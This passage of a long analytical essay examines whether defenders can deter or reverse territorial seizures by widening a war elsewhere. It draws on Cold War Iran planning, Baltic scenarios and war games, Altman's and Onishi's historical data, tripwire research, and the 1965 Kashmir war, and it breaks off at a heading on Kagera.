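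At a later meeting Brown suggested arming the Chinese. According to the State Department summary, Brzezinski answered that China was unlikely to fight the Soviet Union if the United States would not fight in Iran. On that view, widening the war could not replace defending Iran, because it depended on that defence. Muskie worried about bluffing. The officials settled on a warning that Soviet action in Iran "could lead to a direct military confrontation". When Muskie read it to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that September, Gromyko described it as piling "word upon word".

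In October, Pentagon staff assessed ten options in a top secret paper, including support for insurgents in Soviet client states, strikes on Cuba and naval blockades. According to Fitzsimmons, a useful option had to change Soviet calculations about continuing the invasion, win something to trade in a settlement, or draw Soviet forces away from the main effort. The staff then had to weigh those benefits against the risks of Soviet counter-attacks in kind and general war.

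The participants disagreed about widening the war, largely because they compared it with different alternatives. Some assumed that Iran could not be defended, and saw widening as a risky but acceptable alternative to nuclear war or Soviet control of the country. Others expected to defend Iran directly and doubted that attacks elsewhere would add much.

Ronald Reagan's administration adopted the idea and called it "counteroffensives". In 1982 the Defense Department told Congress that the prospect of carrying a war to other arenas was part of the most effective deterrent to Soviet aggression. Officials said the United States should be able to respond to an attack in the Gulf by striking Cuba, Libya, Vietnam or Soviet Asia. A government strategy review, *Issue Paper, NSSD 1-82*, also treated the threat of escalation as an essential part of deterrence in Southwest Asia.

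The idea influenced the Navy most. In the 1980s, the Navy planned to attack Soviet ships and coastal targets around the world, no matter where a war began. Other parts of the government mentioned widening a war less and less after Reagan's first few years in office. The Soviets never attacked the Gulf, so the strategy was never tested.

### Why the valuable targets are the dangerous ones

Walter Slocombe, a senior Pentagon official, raised the main objection in a memorandum about the 1980 paper. He wrote that feasible options, such as striking Cuba, would have too little effect on Soviet capabilities or incentives in Iran. Options that would matter, such as a Chinese attack on the Soviet Union, were too unlikely to rely on.

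The scholar Joshua Epstein reached a similar conclusion in a 1983 article in *International Security*, and added that the most valuable targets also carried the highest risk of further escalation. Epstein distinguished four purposes that widening might serve:

- **Punishment.** The defender threatens enough damage to deter the attack.
- **Hostage-taking.** It seizes something to exchange in a settlement.
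- **Compensation.** It takes a valuable asset or territory to make up for the loss.
- **Diversion.** It ties down or distracts the challenger's forces and leaders.

Each purpose calls for a different kind of target. A hostage is useful only if the challenger wants it back badly enough to give up what it seized. With compensation, both sides may keep their gains, in which case the original seizure holds. A diversion works only if the challenger cares enough about the second place to send forces there.

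Epstein argued that choosing a target required knowing how much the Kremlin valued it. That was hard to judge in peacetime and harder in war, when values change. The operation would also use American forces that might do more good in the main theatre. Epstein found the strategy neither clear nor credible. A 1984 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, was also sceptical.

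The worked example treated the chance of recovering the loss (q) and the chance of general war (r) as separate numbers. Slocombe and Epstein in effect argued that attacking better targets raises both. With the example's other values unchanged, attacking a minor target with a q of 0.2 and an r of 0.02 would be worth −3 to the defender, and attacking a vital target with a q of 0.8 and an r of 0.12 would be worth −4. A target in between could still be worth attacking, so the objection depends on how quickly the chance of general war rises with the target's value.

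### Four replies to a seizure in the Baltic

Fitzsimmons applied these arguments to a hypothetical Russian invasion of a Baltic state. Russia's most likely aim would be to open a land route through Belarus and Lithuania to Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland. In the scenario, Russia takes territory and can hold it against a concerted counter-attack, but uses no nuclear weapons and makes no major attack on American soil.

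Fitzsimmons assessed four responses by three criteria: potential value, risk of escalation, and harm to other priorities. A response could be valuable as coercion, as a source of bargaining chips or as a diversion. Fitzsimmons compared the risk of escalation with the already considerable risk that fighting Russia directly in the Baltic would escalate. This makes widening the war look less risky than it would if compared with accepting the loss, which NATO could also do.

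The easiest target was the Russian force in Syria, then probably a few thousand people at an air base, a naval base and other sites. American cruise missiles could kill dozens or hundreds of them and destroy ships and aircraft without striking Russian territory. The risk of escalation was modest and the cost fairly low. But Moscow would have known before it invaded that these forces were exposed, and a government willing to risk war with NATO would be unlikely to give up its gains to protect them.

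Stopping Russian shipping would threaten more. Russia exported most of its crude oil, over 80% of it by sea, and oil and gas supplied more than a third of federal revenue. The damage from a blockade can also grow over time with little loss of life. But more than half of Russia's containerised sea trade and over a third of its seaborne crude went through Baltic ports, where the war would probably have stopped both anyway.

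The allied navies would have to concentrate on the Pacific and perhaps the Mediterranean, and would need Japanese and South Korean help to close Vladivostok. Russia could meanwhile trade overland with China and strengthen its hold on the captured territory. The blockade seemed unlikely to reverse the seizure, but Fitzsimmons thought it had some deterrent value and a manageable risk of escalation, as long as NATO did not appear to be hunting Russia's nuclear-armed submarines.

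Strikes on Russia's Far East could hit army bases, a few dozen warships and more than 200 combat aircraft. They would be less dangerous if NATO had already struck Russian territory near the Baltic, because they would then be a further step in the same campaign. Otherwise, they might provoke a limited nuclear strike, or Moscow might take them for the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces. The attacks would also use long-range missiles that the United States needed in Europe and to deter China. Fitzsimmons expected real damage but no decisive effect, because Russian leaders would probably have accepted the risk of such losses in advance.

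An invasion of Crimea was the only one of the four options that threatened something Russia might value as much as its Baltic gains, and the only one likely to draw substantial Russian forces away. For the same reasons, it was the most likely to provoke escalation, including nuclear use. The operation would be about as large as the Baltic counter-offensive it was meant to avoid, and would need support from Ukraine, Turkey and other Black Sea states. Baltic governments might also conclude that their allies preferred to fight elsewhere.

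A planner would draw up a different list today, because the Syrian government that hosted the Russian bases fell in 2024 and Russia and Ukraine have been fighting a full-scale war since 2022. On Fitzsimmons's list, though, coercive value and escalation risk rose together, much as Epstein had expected. Fitzsimmons added that Western leaders would take such risks only when the stakes were high, which is also when Moscow would be most willing to endure punishment.

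Fitzsimmons still saw a limited role for widening a war. Before a crisis, Russian leaders might agree that NATO's options for doing so were too weak or too dangerous, but be unsure that NATO would reject them. Visible planning could exploit that doubt at little cost.

After a seizure, NATO could also widen the war by striking elsewhere before it counter-attacked, to show that it was prepared to accept losses. This would make its threat of a counter-offensive more believable to Russia, which would be counting on divisions within NATO and the fear of nuclear war to prevent one. NATO would still need forces able to retake the ground, because without them Russia would have little reason to fear the threat.

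### Games about a rapid seizure

In a war game, people play governments or commanders and respond to one another's decisions. David Shlapak and Michael Johnson published RAND's best-known games on the Baltic in 2016. Military and civilian experts played both sides of a Russian invasion, and Russian forces reached the outskirts of Tallinn or Riga within 60 hours in every game. The games tested local defence, and a blockade could hardly have affected fighting that Russia was winning within three days. Fitzsimmons found that most later analysts also expected Russia to succeed, leaving NATO to choose between a counter-attack with heavy losses and accepting the seizure while it negotiated.

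A December 2025 game focused more on political decisions. The newspaper *Die Welt* organised it with the German Wargaming Centre at Helmut Schmidt University, a German armed forces university. The 16 players were former senior German and NATO officials, legislators and security experts. According to Forsal's *Weszliby jak w masło. Polska i Niemcy zostawiły sojusznika na pastwę Rosji*, the scenario was set in October 2026. Russia claimed there was a humanitarian crisis in Kaliningrad and used about 15,000 troops to seize Marijampolė, a Lithuanian town of about 35,000 people. The town is where the main road from Poland to the Baltic states crosses the transit route between Belarus and Kaliningrad.

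The American side believed enough of the humanitarian story that it did not invoke Article 5, NATO's commitment to collective defence. Germany hesitated, and its brigade in Lithuania did not intervene, partly because Russian drones had mined the roads around its base. Poland mobilised but sent no troops. Within days Russia had undermined NATO's credibility and come to dominate the Baltic states. Franz-Stefan Gady, who played the Russian chief of staff, said that he and his colleagues on the Russian side had known Germany would hesitate, and that this was enough to win.

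News accounts describe decisions about invoking Article 5, mobilising and sending troops to Lithuania. Nobody in these accounts proposed a blockade or an attack elsewhere, and it is unclear whether the organisers excluded such responses or the players did not consider them. Play also moved too quickly to show whether economic pressure could have dislodged Russia before the crisis ended.

Several critics objected to the set-up. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, said it seemed to assume that NATO had no early warning, stayed passive while Russia massed troops, and kept its forces in Lithuania out of forward positions, according to Holod's *Назван необходимый для успешного вторжения в Литву размер российской военной группировки* (2026). Giedrius Premeneckas, Lithuania's defence chief of staff, said the country had 17,000 troops in peacetime and 58,000 after mobilisation, enough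 to defend Marijampolė. The retired Lithuanian colonel Gintaras Bagdonas called the scenario nonsense, but suspected that the organisers had deliberately worsened their own position to test political decision-making, according to bb.lv's *«Это чушь!»* (2026).

Premeneckas also proposed the kind of reply that the published accounts lack. Forsal quoted him as saying that NATO should warn Russia it would lose Kaliningrad if it started such an operation. In Epstein's terms, Kaliningrad could serve as a hostage or as compensation, and Premeneckas expected Russia to find the territory very hard to sustain. But Kaliningrad is Russian territory stocked with advanced missiles, so, as with Crimea, the features that make it valuable also make it dangerous to attack.

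A game in Vilnius in October 2026 examined Kaliningrad's weaknesses. Twenty current and former officials, security experts and other specialists played out social unrest, a military mutiny and an environmental disaster there, according to Lrytas' *Rusijos Achilo kulnas* (2026). The players representing Lithuania, Poland and their partners took the initiative, while the Russian side struggled to contain each crisis without losing political control. These crises began inside Kaliningrad, so the game did not test how Moscow would react if NATO threatened to take the territory in response to Russia seizing a Lithuanian town.

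### A game in which both sides widened

Players in an older Pentagon game had much more freedom. In late 1973, American officials played out a Soviet invasion of Iran set in 1976. One team played the United States, another played the Soviet Union, and a control group represented everyone else. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *SCYLLA III-73 Quick Look* and the final report describe the options each team chose and rejected.

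The American team wanted Soviet forces out of Iran before any negotiation. It first used 54 tactical nuclear weapons against Soviet troops and supply lines in Iran, but rejected attacks on Soviet territory and on Soviet ships in the Persian Gulf. The Soviet team rejected attacking American aircraft carriers or spreading the fighting to other countries, and responded with a conventional drive on Tehran. The American team then used another 117 nuclear weapons in Iran.

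At that point the Soviet team saw no way to save face inside Iran and widened the war. It used about 200 nuclear weapons against Iranian forces, American bases on Guam, and five carrier groups in the Mediterranean, the Pacific and the Gulf of Oman. It believed the American public would not regard Guam as part of the homeland. The American team was appalled by the attack on Guam, but it did not strike Soviet territory. Instead, it mined and blockaded straits and Soviet ports, and ordered conventional attacks on Soviet and allied shipping.

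The Americans hoped the naval campaign would give them a bargaining chip and show their resolve, while looking like a step down from nuclear war. The Soviet players took the campaign as the first real evidence that Washington was ready for conciliatory negotiations. They offered to talk to Iran but not to the United States, withdrew from the north-east of the country, and consolidated their hold on the north-west. When play ended, the seizure had partly held, after an estimated 500,000 civilian casualties in Iran.

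This result complicates Fitzsimmons's case for widening as a signal of resolve. The naval campaign looked mild because it followed hundreds of nuclear explosions, though it might have looked bold after a bloodless seizure. The two teams also interpreted the signal differently. The game gives some support to Schelling's view that players recognise geographical limits, since both teams treated ships and Guam as distinct from the homelands and avoided an all-out nuclear exchange.

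Morgan (2012) reported in *Dancing with the Bear* that a growing number of Pentagon games since the late 1990s had ended in uncontrolled escalation, even though the scenarios called for limited American intervention against much weaker opponents. Analysts first blamed aggressive opposing teams or the futuristic weapons in some scenarios, but the pattern persisted across many kinds of players and scenarios. After a 2004 game surprised both players and controllers, the Air Force commissioned the study that became RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008).

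### Whether planners prepare for the right seizure

Kofman (2020), in *Getting the Fait Accompli Problem Right in U.S. Strategy*, argued that too much war gaming had fixed American attention on the wrong cases, because occupying all three Baltic states or invading Taiwan would be a conquest rather than a fait accompli. Kofman also saw no political value for Russia in seizing the Suwałki corridor, the strip of land between Belarus and Kaliningrad, and thought the operation would make sense only if Russia first controlled Belarus.

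A town on the Estonian border or the demilitarised Norwegian archipelago of Svalbard was a more plausible target, though still an unlikely one. The seizure of a single town in the 2025 game is closer to a fait accompli than RAND's invasion was, but the town lies in the area whose value Kofman questioned. Russia's use of Belarus to invade Ukraine in 2022 has weakened the objection about access.

Kofman argued more broadly that leaders care about a place's political value and whether the other side will fight for it. New weapons change that judgment only slightly. A small garrison, such as the one Sweden placed on the island of Gotland, may change it more.

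Two earlier works had made the opposing case. *Against the Great Powers* (2018) argued that the fait accompli is the best offensive strategy for a weaker state when both sides are vulnerable to nuclear attack, because the stronger side may decide that reversing the seizure would be too harmful to attempt. *One War Is Not Enough* (2020) emphasised how hard it is to stop a larger force from overrunning allies before American help arrives. These arguments hold in part despite Kofman's criticism, because Kofman accepted that an adversary's estimate of American resolve may depend on the losses it expects the United States to suffer, and those losses depend on the military balance.

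Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 also showed that large wars of conquest remain possible. But Ukraine had no ally bound by treaty to fight for it, so the invasion does not contradict Kofman's narrower claim that such attacks on states with powerful allies are improbable. American planners still focus on the fait accompli. *The Next National Defense Strategy* predicted that preventing one against Taiwan would remain a critical task. It also cited games in which the United States would probably run out of critical precision munitions in less than a week, which would leave few for attacks in a second theatre.

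As Fitzsimmons noted, Kofman recommended in 2016 that NATO deter Russia by threatening to widen a war with air and naval power. But that threat is harder to use against the seizures Kofman considered most likely. If leaders would accept the risks of widening a war only for high stakes, they would struggle to justify blockading Russia over an Arctic island or a border town.

### What games can and cannot show

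War games are good at showing how people reason under given assumptions. Bartłomiej Kot, who played Poland's prime minister in the Lithuania game, told *The Wall Street Journal* that when Russia talked of escalation, his side instinctively assumed it should be the one to de-escalate. A challenger could exploit that instinct. But the reactions of 16 people do not show how often real governments would behave this way, and a scenario that begins with a successful surprise cannot show how likely that surprise is.

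The 1973 game started from a point that required nuclear weapons because its designers wanted to study nuclear options, so it does not estimate how often a Soviet move into Iran would have become nuclear. Its evidence about misunderstanding is more useful. Neither team could predict the other's response precisely, even within a fairly narrow range of options, and the organisers saw each team misjudge the other's intentions.

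The later series of escalating games is harder to interpret. Teams escalated across a wide range of games, so one reckless team is unlikely to explain the pattern, but the lack of real casualties could have made every team bolder. Real crises, such as the one in 2026 in which Iran widened a war, do not have this problem. Games played by language models raise separate questions about the players.

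RAND's Baltic games and the Lithuania game did not compare defenders who could widen the war with defenders who could not, so Russia's success in them is mainly evidence about local defence and allied hesitation. To measure the effect of widening, organisers would need to run the same seizure many times, letting some defenders respond elsewhere and confining others to the place attacked. They would also need to continue each game long enough for a blockade to take effect.

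## What the record of territorial seizures since 1918 shows

History offers far more seizures than war games do, and the governments involved faced real losses, but nobody can rerun a real seizure with the defender's fleet removed. Dan Altman's 2026 book *Taking Territory* is based on 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center. Altman's 2020 article, *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, used what were then new and more comprehensive data to revise the history of conquest since the Second World War.

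An attempt counts as conquest if a state sends armed forces to take territory from another state and intends to keep it. Failed attempts count, but raids and occupations intended to be temporary do not. Researchers therefore have to judge what a government intended, which is difficult when its troops left after a few days.

Earlier researchers had catalogued militarised disputes, territorial claims and completed transfers of territory. Lists of transfers leave out failed attempts, and lists of disputes mix seizures with border shootings and naval harassment. Altman drew on this work to identify the seizures themselves. Past studies had concluded that a norm against taking territory made conquest much rarer after 1945 and almost ended it after 1975. Altman found that attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than those studies suggested.

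Before 1945, challengers often started a war and then occupied a large area. They now more often seize a small region and try to avoid a war. Seizures of small places with few people and no garrison have not declined, which suggests that the norm against conquest does not restrain every form of it. Altman concluded that the main constraint is on aggression likely to cause a war. A defender's ability to strike elsewhere could strengthen that constraint, but the data do not show whether it does.

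### When seizures hold and when they lead to war

In the doctoral thesis *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), Altman found that states gained territory far more often by fait accompli than by threatening an owner into ceding it. This does not show what share of seizures held, since states may attempt seizures more often than they demand territory.

Seizing territory remains risky. Miscalculated faits accomplis have started many wars since 1945, according to the Dickey Center. The challenger in the earlier worked example could tolerate only a one in five chance of a damaging response. Many real challengers may have misjudged the defender, but a failed seizure can also do the challenger little harm, as when troops land on an uninhabited reef and leave when a stronger patrol arrives.

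According to the 2020 article, seizing territory is less likely to lead to war when few people live there and no garrison defends it. These two factors are not fully independent, since towns are more likely than reefs to have garrisons.

The rate at which seizures led to war does not measure how often they failed. A defender may retake an empty island with few deaths, and researchers usually count a conflict as a war only if it causes about a thousand battle deaths or more. A lower risk of war over thinly populated territory therefore does not mean that challengers kept such territory more often. A challenger can also fight a war and keep its gain, as Turkey did in northern Cyprus in 1974.

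### Why military power did not predict war

Altman found that relative military power did not predict which seizures led to war. Strong defenders were not more likely to fight, and challengers were not less likely to provoke war when they were much stronger than the defender. A defender's wider strength could still matter a great deal, because the way challengers choose their targets could produce the same result.

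Suppose some defenders have strong options elsewhere and others have weak ones. Over the same kind of territory, defenders with strong options are more likely to fight. Challengers know this, so they take mostly empty land from them and save their attacks on towns for defenders with weak options. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Defender's options elsewhere | War after seizure of empty land | War after seizure of a town | Share of seizures that take a town | Overall war rate |
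|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10% | 60% | One in ten | 15% |
| Weak | 5% | 20% | Two in three | 15% |

When the adversary has strong options for widening a conflict, seizing empty land is twice as likely to lead to war, and seizing a town is three times as likely to. These options also lead challengers to leave most towns alone, so the overall rate of war is the same whether the options are strong or weak.

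Comparing seizures of similar places would remove some of this distortion. But a challenger that takes a town from a strong defender probably has some reason to think that defender will not fight, and that reason may not appear in any dataset. The comparison would also leave out seizures that challengers considered and abandoned.

Some evidence suggests that challengers do choose this way. The 2020 article found that they had increasingly targeted places with few people and no garrison. Altman's thesis examined gaps in the red lines that defenders draw to deter seizures. It found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 had targeted a geographical grey area, meaning either an ambiguous stretch of border or an island awkwardly placed between two states' core territories. A challenger can move into such a place without clearly crossing a line, and Altman found that this made it easier to gain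 territory without provoking war.

The two-thirds figure does not by itself prove that challengers calculated carefully. States tend to quarrel over places where the border is unclear, so many seizures would happen there even if challengers ignored the likely reply. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how many disputed places were grey areas that nobody seized.

The data also include no measure of a defender's ability to widen a conflict. Standard indices of national power combine measures such as population, energy use and military spending. Two defenders with the same total could differ greatly in what they can do elsewhere, if one has a navy near the challenger's shipping lanes and the other has a large army it cannot transport. A useful measure would have to cover naval strength outside the disputed area, control over markets or routes the challenger needs, and allies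 near the challenger's borders. Researchers would have to measure these as they stood before the seizure, since a defender may discover or build new options afterwards.

### What happens when the defender demands the territory back

A defender that has failed to prevent a seizure can threaten the challenger and hope it leaves without a war. In *Compellence and Coercive Diplomacy as a Response to Faits Accomplis*, a Japanese-language study published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, Onishi (2023) examined how often such threats work. The study used an existing dataset of 210 military threats from 1918 to 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour. Onishi checked the 104 cases from 1946 onwards and kept those in which the target of the threat had already changed the situation, apparently meant to keep the change, and faced a demand to undo it.

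Ten cases qualified. They include some large invasions, as well as moves that took no territory, such as placing missiles in an allied country.

| Challenger's move | Defender making the demand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia occupied the Buraimi oasis, 1952 | Britain | Britain retook it by force in 1955 |
| Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal, 1956 | Britain and France | Egypt kept the canal |
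| The Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba, 1962 | United States | The Soviet Union removed them |
| Pakistan occupied Kanjarkot, in the Rann of Kutch, 1965 | India | Pakistan left under a ceasefire, then won the area in arbitration |
| Egypt closed the Straits of Tiran, 1967 | Israel | Israel reopened them by war |
| Israel held the Sinai after capturing it in 1967 | Egypt, from 1969 | Israel kept it after the ceasefire |
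| Syria moved anti-aircraft missiles into Lebanon's Bekaa Valley, 1981 | Israel | The missiles stayed until Israel destroyed them in 1982 |
| Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands, 1982 | Britain | Britain retook them |
| Iraq annexed Kuwait, 1990 | United States | A coalition expelled Iraq in 1991 |
| Eritrea occupied Badme, 1998 | Ethiopia | Ethiopia retook it in 1999 |

Of the ten demands, only the one over Cuba succeeded. In the full dataset, threats worked 41% of the time, and 33% of the time after the Second World War. Ten cases are too few to be sure that threats work less often against faits accomplis, because a true success rate of one in three would still produce one success or none in about a tenth of such samples. But Onishi noted that Altman had also found that threats mostly failed after land grabs. In Altman's cases, many defenders either retook the territory with a fait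 accompli of their own or ended up at war.

By Onishi's count, defenders used force to restore the old position in six of the nine cases where their threats failed, although in the Bekaa Valley they did so a year after the immediate crisis had ended with the missiles still in place. Argentina, Iraq and Eritrea, the three challengers in the table that seized territory after 1975, each lost it in the war that followed. Three wars are weak evidence, since challengers with a one in four chance of winning each would still lose all three about 42% of the time. The ten cases also cannot show how often faits accomplis hold in general, because they exclude defenders who accepted a loss without making a threat.

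Onishi found three reasons for the failures:

- In five cases the challenger believed the defender would not use force. It often expected the defender's ally, usually the United States, to restrain it, or thought the defender had more important interests elsewhere.
- In seven cases it believed it could cope with an attack. Pakistan in 1965 and Israel in 1969 did have a military advantage in the fighting that took place, but four of the other challengers were simply wrong.
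- In two cases, Suez and the Falklands, success made retreat politically dangerous. Argentina's military government had originally planned to expel the British garrison, withdraw its own troops and negotiate. It dropped the plan after crowds celebrated the landing.

Every failure involved at least one of the two beliefs about the defender, whether mistaken or well-founded. Domestic pressure never appeared without such a belief, so the cases do not show whether it would have been enough on its own.

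In at least five cases the challenger had formed these beliefs before it acted. A government that expected a strong reply would probably not have seized the territory, so defenders tend to face challengers who are unusually optimistic. Such governments do not easily change their minds. The United States repeatedly warned Argentina's leaders that Britain was preparing to fight and that Argentina would lose, but they continued to believe otherwise. Onishi doubted that anything short of fighting would correct a challenger's confidence in its own forces.

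A threat to widen the conflict may not be enough, because a challenger that knew about the defender's distant options beforehand has probably already decided that the defender will not use them or that it can survive them. An option the challenger overlooked might have more effect. In the 1965 crisis, for example, India threatened to open a front in Punjab, where its army had the advantage, but a British-mediated ceasefire ended the crisis before it was clear whether the threat would have persuaded Pakistan to back down.

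Onishi also considered only military pressure, so the study does not show how often trade embargoes or financial sanctions recover a loss. These cases also suggest that a defender may struggle to widen a conflict when it needs help from an ally, because the ally may prefer to stop the conflict. The United States urged restraint on Britain over Buraimi and on Israel over the Bekaa missiles.

### Whether small garrisons deter seizures

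Altman's finding that a seizure is less likely to provoke war where there is no garrison seems to support Schelling's argument for tripwires.

The comparison probably overstates the effect. Governments tend to put troops in places they value and might have fought for those places anyway. A challenger that attacks a garrison also has to start shooting, which brings both sides closer to war even if nobody at home demands revenge. Some of the garrisons may have been more than tripwires because they were strong enough to put up a serious fight.

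Much of the tripwire debate concerns troops sent to protect an ally. A government that sends such troops can back out more easily than one defending its own soil. Reiter and Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, argued that these deployments do little to deter an attack if they are too small to stop or significantly slow it. Soldiers' deaths may not make their government fight. American losses in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993 led to no public demand for a larger intervention, and the troops eventually left. In October 1941, before the United States entered the Second World War, German submarine attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 Americans, but President Franklin Roosevelt ordered no retaliation.

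An attacker may also go ahead even if it expects that killing foreign troops will draw their government into the conflict. A quick victory may give it an island or mountain range that is easier to defend, which makes intervention look harder. This matters less if the defender has good options elsewhere, such as striking the attacker's tankers, which the captured terrain does not protect.

But distant pressure usually takes time, and a challenger that expects a short war may disregard it. Alfred von Schlieffen, who designed Germany's plan for a rapid attack through Belgium, dismissed the threat of a British naval blockade for this reason. Reiter and Poast argued that a large British force in Belgium before July 1914 would have deterred Germany, since Schlieffen had written that a march through the country would be very difficult if the English army were there. Belgium's neutrality made such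 a deployment politically difficult, and nobody can know what Germany would have done. Germany did eventually lose the territory it had taken in Belgium, but only after four years of war.

Reiter and Poast's strongest evidence comes from Korea. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Joseph Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin asked how many American troops were there, heard that it might be 20,000, and declined. By September, North Korea estimated that between 500 and 2,400 remained. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, and insisted on a quick victory so that the Americans would not have time to respond in strength.

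Some historians have emphasised a January 1950 speech in which the American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, appeared to leave South Korea outside the area the United States would defend. Reiter and Poast answered that Soviet and Chinese officials privately regarded the speech as a smokescreen, and that Stalin still worried about American intervention afterwards.

The Korean comparison is still imperfect. Between Stalin's two decisions, the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb and the Communists won the Chinese civil war, and either event could have made him bolder. The North also wanted all of South Korea, so the case may be a poor guide to small seizures. Stalin hoped to avoid American intervention and failed, which shows that the small size of a defender's local force can be a poor guide to how the defender will respond to an attack.

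Schelling's main example, West Berlin, looks weaker now that archives are open. Reiter and Poast reported that neither Stalin nor his successor Nikita Khrushchev intended to invade the city, so the Western garrison had no planned attack to deter. But Soviet leaders might never have discussed an invasion because the garrison made it unattractive, and that is hard to rule out from records of meetings.

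Survey experiments have tested whether soldiers' deaths create public pressure to fight. Reiter and Poast cited an experiment by Michael Tomz in which respondents disapproved more strongly of a president who failed to carry out a threat if 20 Americans had died in the first fighting. But the president in that experiment had already made a threat. In a more direct test, *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments*, Musgrave and Ward (2021) found that attacks on American troops stationed abroad increased support for escalation only modestly. The responses were more consistent with a desire for revenge than with concern for the country's reputation.

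Musgrave and Ward (2023) combined vignette and conjoint experiments in *The Tripwire Effect*. In vignette experiments, respondents read a short scenario in which the researchers vary a particular detail. In conjoint experiments, the researchers vary many details at once to estimate how much each one matters. They found that the tripwire effect was, at best, far weaker than many analysts and policymakers assume.

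These experiments measured what Americans say about imaginary attacks, not how leaders respond to real ones. Reiter and Poast also cited Rachel Stein's finding that leaders can use the right rhetoric to turn a public's desire for revenge into support. Soldiers' deaths may therefore help a leader who already wants to widen a conflict, without compelling a leader who does not. By contrast, *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argued that a small force does constrain its government's choices, through a nationalism found in every country. The American surveys make a strong version of that claim hard to accept, but they cover only one country.

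A small garrison may still be useful in the places challengers now prefer. Reiter and Poast accepted that the number of troops needed varies, and on a remote island even a platoon could make a bloodless landing impossible. Altman found that challengers increasingly choose ungarrisoned places, which fits this view but does not explain the choice. A challenger might avoid a garrison because it fears the defender's reply or because it wants an easy landing.

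### Officers who seize territory for their own reasons

In Tarar's and Maass's models, a state weighs the value of the territory against the likely reply. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, found that the material or ethnic value of the disputed land largely could not explain attempts at conquest since 1945. They argued that those responsible often seize territory "to be seen seizing it". Military officers may take a small area to win promotion or political office, especially where the armed forces have more political power. According to the Dickey Center, *Taking Territory* likewise emphasises image, domestic politics and officers' ambitions.

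Anderson (2024), in *Inadvertent Expansion*, found that national leaders had neither intended nor initially authorised nearly a quarter of great powers' coercive territorial acquisitions since the nineteenth century. That figure covers only great powers and includes the colonial era, when leaders might not hear from a distant commander for weeks, so the share among recent small seizures could be quite different.

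Officers' personal ambitions weaken the case for deterring a seizure by threatening to widen the conflict. An embargo would hurt the whole country, but the officer who planned the landing might be promoted for it, and so could reasonably go ahead even if the country expected to lose overall. Ambitious officers still have reasons to avoid a disastrous war, and seizing an empty island offers them a visible success at fairly low risk. The trend towards such targets is therefore consistent with both personal ambition and careful attention to how the defender might respond.

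Threats may work better on the national leadership after the seizure. If an officer acted without orders, the government can blame the officer and withdraw, which is less humiliating than abandoning its own policy. A defender that wants this outcome has to act before the government publicly adopts the seizure, but a reply that widens the conflict in the first few days could make the government feel it must defend the officer.

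## Conventional crises in which the defender accepted, reversed or widened

Defenders responded differently in five well-known crises. India in 1965 and Tanzania in 1979 responded to a seizure by invading the challenger's territory. Britain retook the Falkland Islands in 1982 without attacking the Argentine mainland. South Vietnam lost the Paracel Islands in 1974 and Ukraine lost Crimea in 2014, and neither seriously tried to retake the territory at the time. In each crisis, at most one of the two opponents had nuclear weapons.

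### Kashmir, 1965

Pakistan's president, Ayub Khan, wanted to reopen the dispute over Kashmir, which a ceasefire line had divided since the first war with India in 1947–48. The plan was to send irregular fighters across the line, start a revolt and make India negotiate. The aim, quoted by Bisaria, a former Indian high commissioner to Pakistan, was to do this "without provoking general war".

According to *‘Just Another Border Incident’* (2019), Ayub and his foreign minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, assumed that Kashmir was ready to rebel, that India did not want war after its defeat by China in 1962, that Pakistan had to act before Indian arms imports ended its chance, and that the United States and Britain would restrain India's retaliation. All four assumptions were wrong. General Muhammad Musa, who commanded the Pakistani army, later wrote that he had warned Ayub that the Kashmiris were not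 ready and that the plan could lead to a general war with a much stronger India. Only months earlier, in the crisis over the Rann of Kutch, India had threatened to open a front in Punjab.

About 1,500 infiltrators began crossing in small groups on 5 August, according to the USI of India, a defence institute in New Delhi. Few Kashmiris joined them. India first responded locally, crossing the ceasefire line and capturing the Haji Pir Pass. On 1 September, Pakistan sent tanks towards Akhnur to cut the road that supplied Indian troops in Kashmir, and by the next day had taken Chhamb.

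India's army was far larger than Pakistan's, but its troops in this part of Kashmir depended on a road that Pakistan might soon control. On 6 September India attacked across the international border towards Lahore, and two days later towards Sialkot. Pakistani forces were still six miles short of Akhnur, and Pakistan moved many of them south to defend its cities. According to Dawn's *War blunders in 1965*, a critical Pakistani account, the attack on Lahore surprised Ayub, who had expected India to respond only in Kashmir, and the second front made him panic.

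The second front was probably not the only reason Akhnur held. Pakistan had changed commanders on 2 September, in the middle of the advance, and lost time that India used to reinforce.

Widening the war was also improvised and dangerous. According to India's officially sponsored history (Prasad and Thapliyal 2011), planners had prepared no contingency plans across the three services, and the air force did not know its role. The Indian advance on Lahore stalled. Pakistan counter-attacked and took the Indian town of Khem Karan, and the Indian army chief wanted to pull back behind the river Beas. The general in charge of the western front refused, according to Open Magazine. The retreat would have exposed a large part of Indian Punjab, which was worth far more to India than Chhamb. In mid-September China threatened to open a front against India in the Himalayas but never did.

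After the ceasefire later that month, each army held land that belonged to the other side. At Tashkent in January 1966, with Soviet mediation, both governments agreed to withdraw their forces to the positions of early August. Pakistan gave up Chhamb and Khem Karan, and India gave up the Haji Pir Pass and its gains in Punjab. The Punjab offensive served two of the purposes that Joshua Epstein distinguished, as a diversion in September and as a hostage in January.

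India's attack on Lahore also let Pakistan present itself as the victim. A columnist in the Daily Times complained that many Pakistanis learn that the war was naked Indian aggression, although most historians regard the attack as a natural response to Pakistan's advance on Akhnur. Open Magazine concluded from the war that any later war over Kashmir would spread along the whole border, but India kept to its own side of the Line of Control at Kargil in 1999, when both states had nuclear weapons.

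### Kagera, 1978–79

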